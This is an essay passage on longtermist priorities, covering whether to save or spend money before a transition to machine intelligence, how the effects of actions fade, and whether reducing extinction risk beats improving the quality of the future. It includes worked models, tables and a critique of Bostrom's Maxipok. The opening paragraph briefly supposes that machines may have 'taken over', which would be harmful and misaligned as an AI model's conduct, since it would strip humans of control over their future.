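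An approaching transition to machine intelligence could overturn the case for investing money now and spending it later. At a 5% annual return, a dollar becomes $1.63 in ten years and about $131 in a century. Waiting ten years is therefore worthwhile if a dollar will then do at least 61% as much good as it does now, and waiting a century if it will do at least 0.8% as much. But even that low threshold may not be met if machines have taken over by then, or a government has secured its power permanently, because money might then buy no influence at all.

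Nobody knows when the transition will arrive, so savers face a risk every year. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that it arrives and makes savings useless. A dollar invested for a year at 5% is then worth 1.05 × 0.9, or 94.5 cents, in expectation, and investing pays only if the return is above about 11%.

Some people might instead save for the transition itself. In *Long Legacies And Fights In An Uncaring Universe*, a discussion on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, one commenter suggests saving resources for the next great revolution, when they would have extra influence. Shares in AI companies might be worth most then. But the managers of a fund that waited would have to recognise the moment and act within months. They would also have missed the chance to train researchers or pay for slow experiments.

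According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord recommends a mixture of work that would help if AGI came next year and work that would help if it came after 2040. A simple model shows why. Suppose that spending four times as much does only twice as much good, because the best projects get money first. Suppose also that AGI arrives either almost immediately, when only money already spent is useful, or after 15 years, when savings will have doubled and are useful too.

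| Chance that AGI arrives almost immediately | Share of the money to spend now |
|---|---|
| 10% | 37% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 90% | 98% |

Even someone who thinks AGI is unlikely to arrive early should spend over a third of the money now, because the first projects are the most valuable and would help whether AGI comes early or late. Saving almost nothing makes sense only for someone nearly certain that AGI will arrive immediately.

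### Effects that fade

All this assumes that actions can have lasting effects. The philosopher Christian Tarsney examines doubts about this in *Can we predictably improve the far future?* A sceptic may agree that the far future is overwhelmingly important but deny that anyone can foresee how present choices will affect it over thousands or millions of years.

One way to model fading is to suppose that an action makes the world better by the same amount every year, until some unrelated event wipes out the difference. A law might last until a revolution, for instance. If such events happen at a constant rate λ, the expected duration of the effect is

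∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) dt = 1/λ.

At 1% a year, the average is a century. The formula also applies to survival. Preventing extinction this year makes a difference only until something else kills everyone, so the hazard rate in later periods limits the value of preventing it.

If civilisation spreads through space, more will be at stake over time, though Sittler notes that a civilisation expanding as a sphere could grow at most with the cube of time. With growth at that rate, the total effect is proportional to 6/λ⁴, so a tenfold fall in λ makes it ten thousand times as large. The value of acting for the distant future therefore depends heavily on how soon conditions stabilise.

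Machine intelligence could make values and institutions far more durable. Suppose λ is 1% a year before the transition to machine intelligence and 1 in 100,000 a year afterwards.

| Time until the transition | Average duration of an effect that begins today |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 90,000 years |
| 100 years | 37,000 years |
| 1,000 years | 105 years |

An effect that begins a thousand years before the transition almost never lasts into the stable period. This may be why history has so few examples of deliberate influence over millennia. *How can we influence the long-term future?* (2019) gives the example of an altruist in 1700, who would have struggled to find any action that changed the result of the industrial revolution. The essay also concludes that if a stable state is still far away, most extinction risk lies in a future that people alive now cannot foresee or do much about.

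Paul Christiano was more optimistic in *We can probably influence the far future* (2014). Ten days later, in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014), he explained why the past could be a poor guide. The distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had little predictable effect on today's world. A merchant's bequest in the year 1000 could have changed who was born in every later generation, but the merchant could not have known whether the changes would be good or bad. If machine intelligence made the division of wealth permanent, as Christiano thought it might, a bequest could have lasting, foreseeable effects.

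MacAskill sets a similar standard in his Forethought essay on path-dependence. An effect counts only if history could easily have gone the other way, the effect lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's life, and it changes how good we expect the future to be. A new border might meet the first two conditions but not the third.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that any action available today can meet such a standard. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* (2023), he argues that nobody can be justified in expecting a non-negligible good influence more than a billion years from now. One of his arguments is that every action has some chance of causing infinitely many good and bad effects that nobody can predict. In an ordinary calculation of expected value, these would swamp any finite benefit, including that of pulling a child out of a pond. The argument is therefore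 a better reason to limit which consequences we count than to favour the next century in particular. A billion years is also a very demanding test, since an effect that lasted 37,000 years would fail it and still be well worth having.

The usual case for preventing extinction depends on most other effects fading, since extinction would not be special if they lasted. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?*, a summary on the EA Forum, describes a challenge by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden. They grant that additional good lives make the world better and that most lives lie in the far future, but question whether this favours preventing extinction over other ways of increasing the population. If the population grew without limit, making it 1% larger today would make every later generation 1% larger, adding about as many lives as raising the chance of survival by 1%. If land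 or food limits the population, however, it returns to that limit within a few generations, and only extinction reduces it permanently.

### A longer future or a better one?

People could also try to improve the future that humanity will have if it survives. Let S be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and Q the value of the future if people avoid it, as a fraction of the best they could achieve. The expected value is S × Q. If S is 80% and Q is 10%, making survival certain raises the expected value from 8% to 10%, while making the surviving future as good as possible raises it to 80%. If Q is already 90%, making survival certain adds 18 percentage points, while perfecting the future adds only eight.

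*Better Futures*, a series of essays from Forethought, argues for working on Q. It treats a near-best future as a narrow target, partly because a future's value may be the product of several factors. A society might have to get ten things right, such as how it treats animals and digital minds and how it shares resources in space. If it scored 80% on each and the scores were multiplied together, it would achieve only 11% of the possible value.

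Common sense suggests otherwise. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which also argues for improving the future, describes a free, peaceful and happy society of a hundred billion people, with hardly any suffering even among animals. Most people would say such a society had achieved much of what matters, and hardly anyone would give it up for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If value has an upper limit and a society like this almost reaches it, Q may be high in most futures in which people survive.

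The target of *Beyond Existential Risk* is a rule that Bostrom calls Maxipok, which tells altruists to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. In the paper's main example, terrorists have a 1% chance of killing everyone with biological weapons. A world government would remove this risk but make all future civilisation 5% less valuable by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. Write P for the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K for the value of the future if people do, with subscript b for doing nothing and x for the action. The change in expected value is

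(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b).

The first part is the gain from a better chance of survival, 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. The second is the change in quality, 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. Forming the world government therefore lowers expected value by 0.04, although it is the right choice under Maxipok. If the risk from terrorists were above 5%, it would be the right choice under both Maxipok and expected value.

Maxipok would be a good guide if almost every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. Bostrom has suggested that sufficiently good civilisations might all improve until they approached the optimum. *Beyond Existential Risk* responds with the example of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it so as not to change. Different groups could also divide space's resources. If half went to people who used them well and half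 to people who wasted them, the future would be worth about half of what it could have been.

Defenders of Maxipok can answer that most lasting mistakes would lose far more than 5% of the possible value. If an early error about values eventually lost 90% of it, that would count as an existential catastrophe, and people following Maxipok would already try to prevent it. The disagreement is therefore partly about definitions. But this answer does not cover the divided future, in which people lose half of the possible value without anything drastic enough to count as a catastrophe.

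The future could also be worse than nothing, and Sittler points out that if Q is negative, a longer future does more harm than good. He thinks people with power will probably have good lives, because they could change their lives or end them if they were not worth living. The danger is to those without power. People killed 65 billion chickens for meat in 2016, most of them bred to grow so fast that their bones and legs failed. A selfish civilisation might treat other minds the same way on a much larger scale. Sittler still advises pessimists against trying to cause extinction, because almost everyone else would oppose them. They could instead offer to support humanity's expansion in return for more concern about suffering.

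*Beyond Existential Risk* lists practical ways to raise Q. Governments could put expiry dates on treaties about digital minds, so that later generations would have to approve them again, or temporarily ban claims on resources in space. They could also prevent any one country or company from dominating the institutions that govern AGI. In the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill adds shaping the character of AI systems. He wants people to debate where AI should fall between a tool that does whatever its user wants, like a hammer, and a system with goals entirely its own. Hundreds of millions of people already ask AI about politics and their private lives, so the answer could affect what future generations value.

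How the risk changes over time also matters for this choice. The last table compares halving this century's risk with making every future century 10% better.

| Risk per century | Gain from halving this century's risk | Gain from making every century 10% better |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 0.5v | 0.4v |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.01% | 800v | 640v |
| 1% this century, then 20% in every later century | 0.025v | 0.5v |

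If the risk is about to rise permanently, improving life is worth twenty times as much as halving today's risk, because civilisation may last only a few more centuries. If the risk will fall, both are worth a great deal, but the figure of 640v depends on the improvement lasting as long as civilisation does. An improvement that faded after ten centuries would be worth only about 0.7v on the same path.
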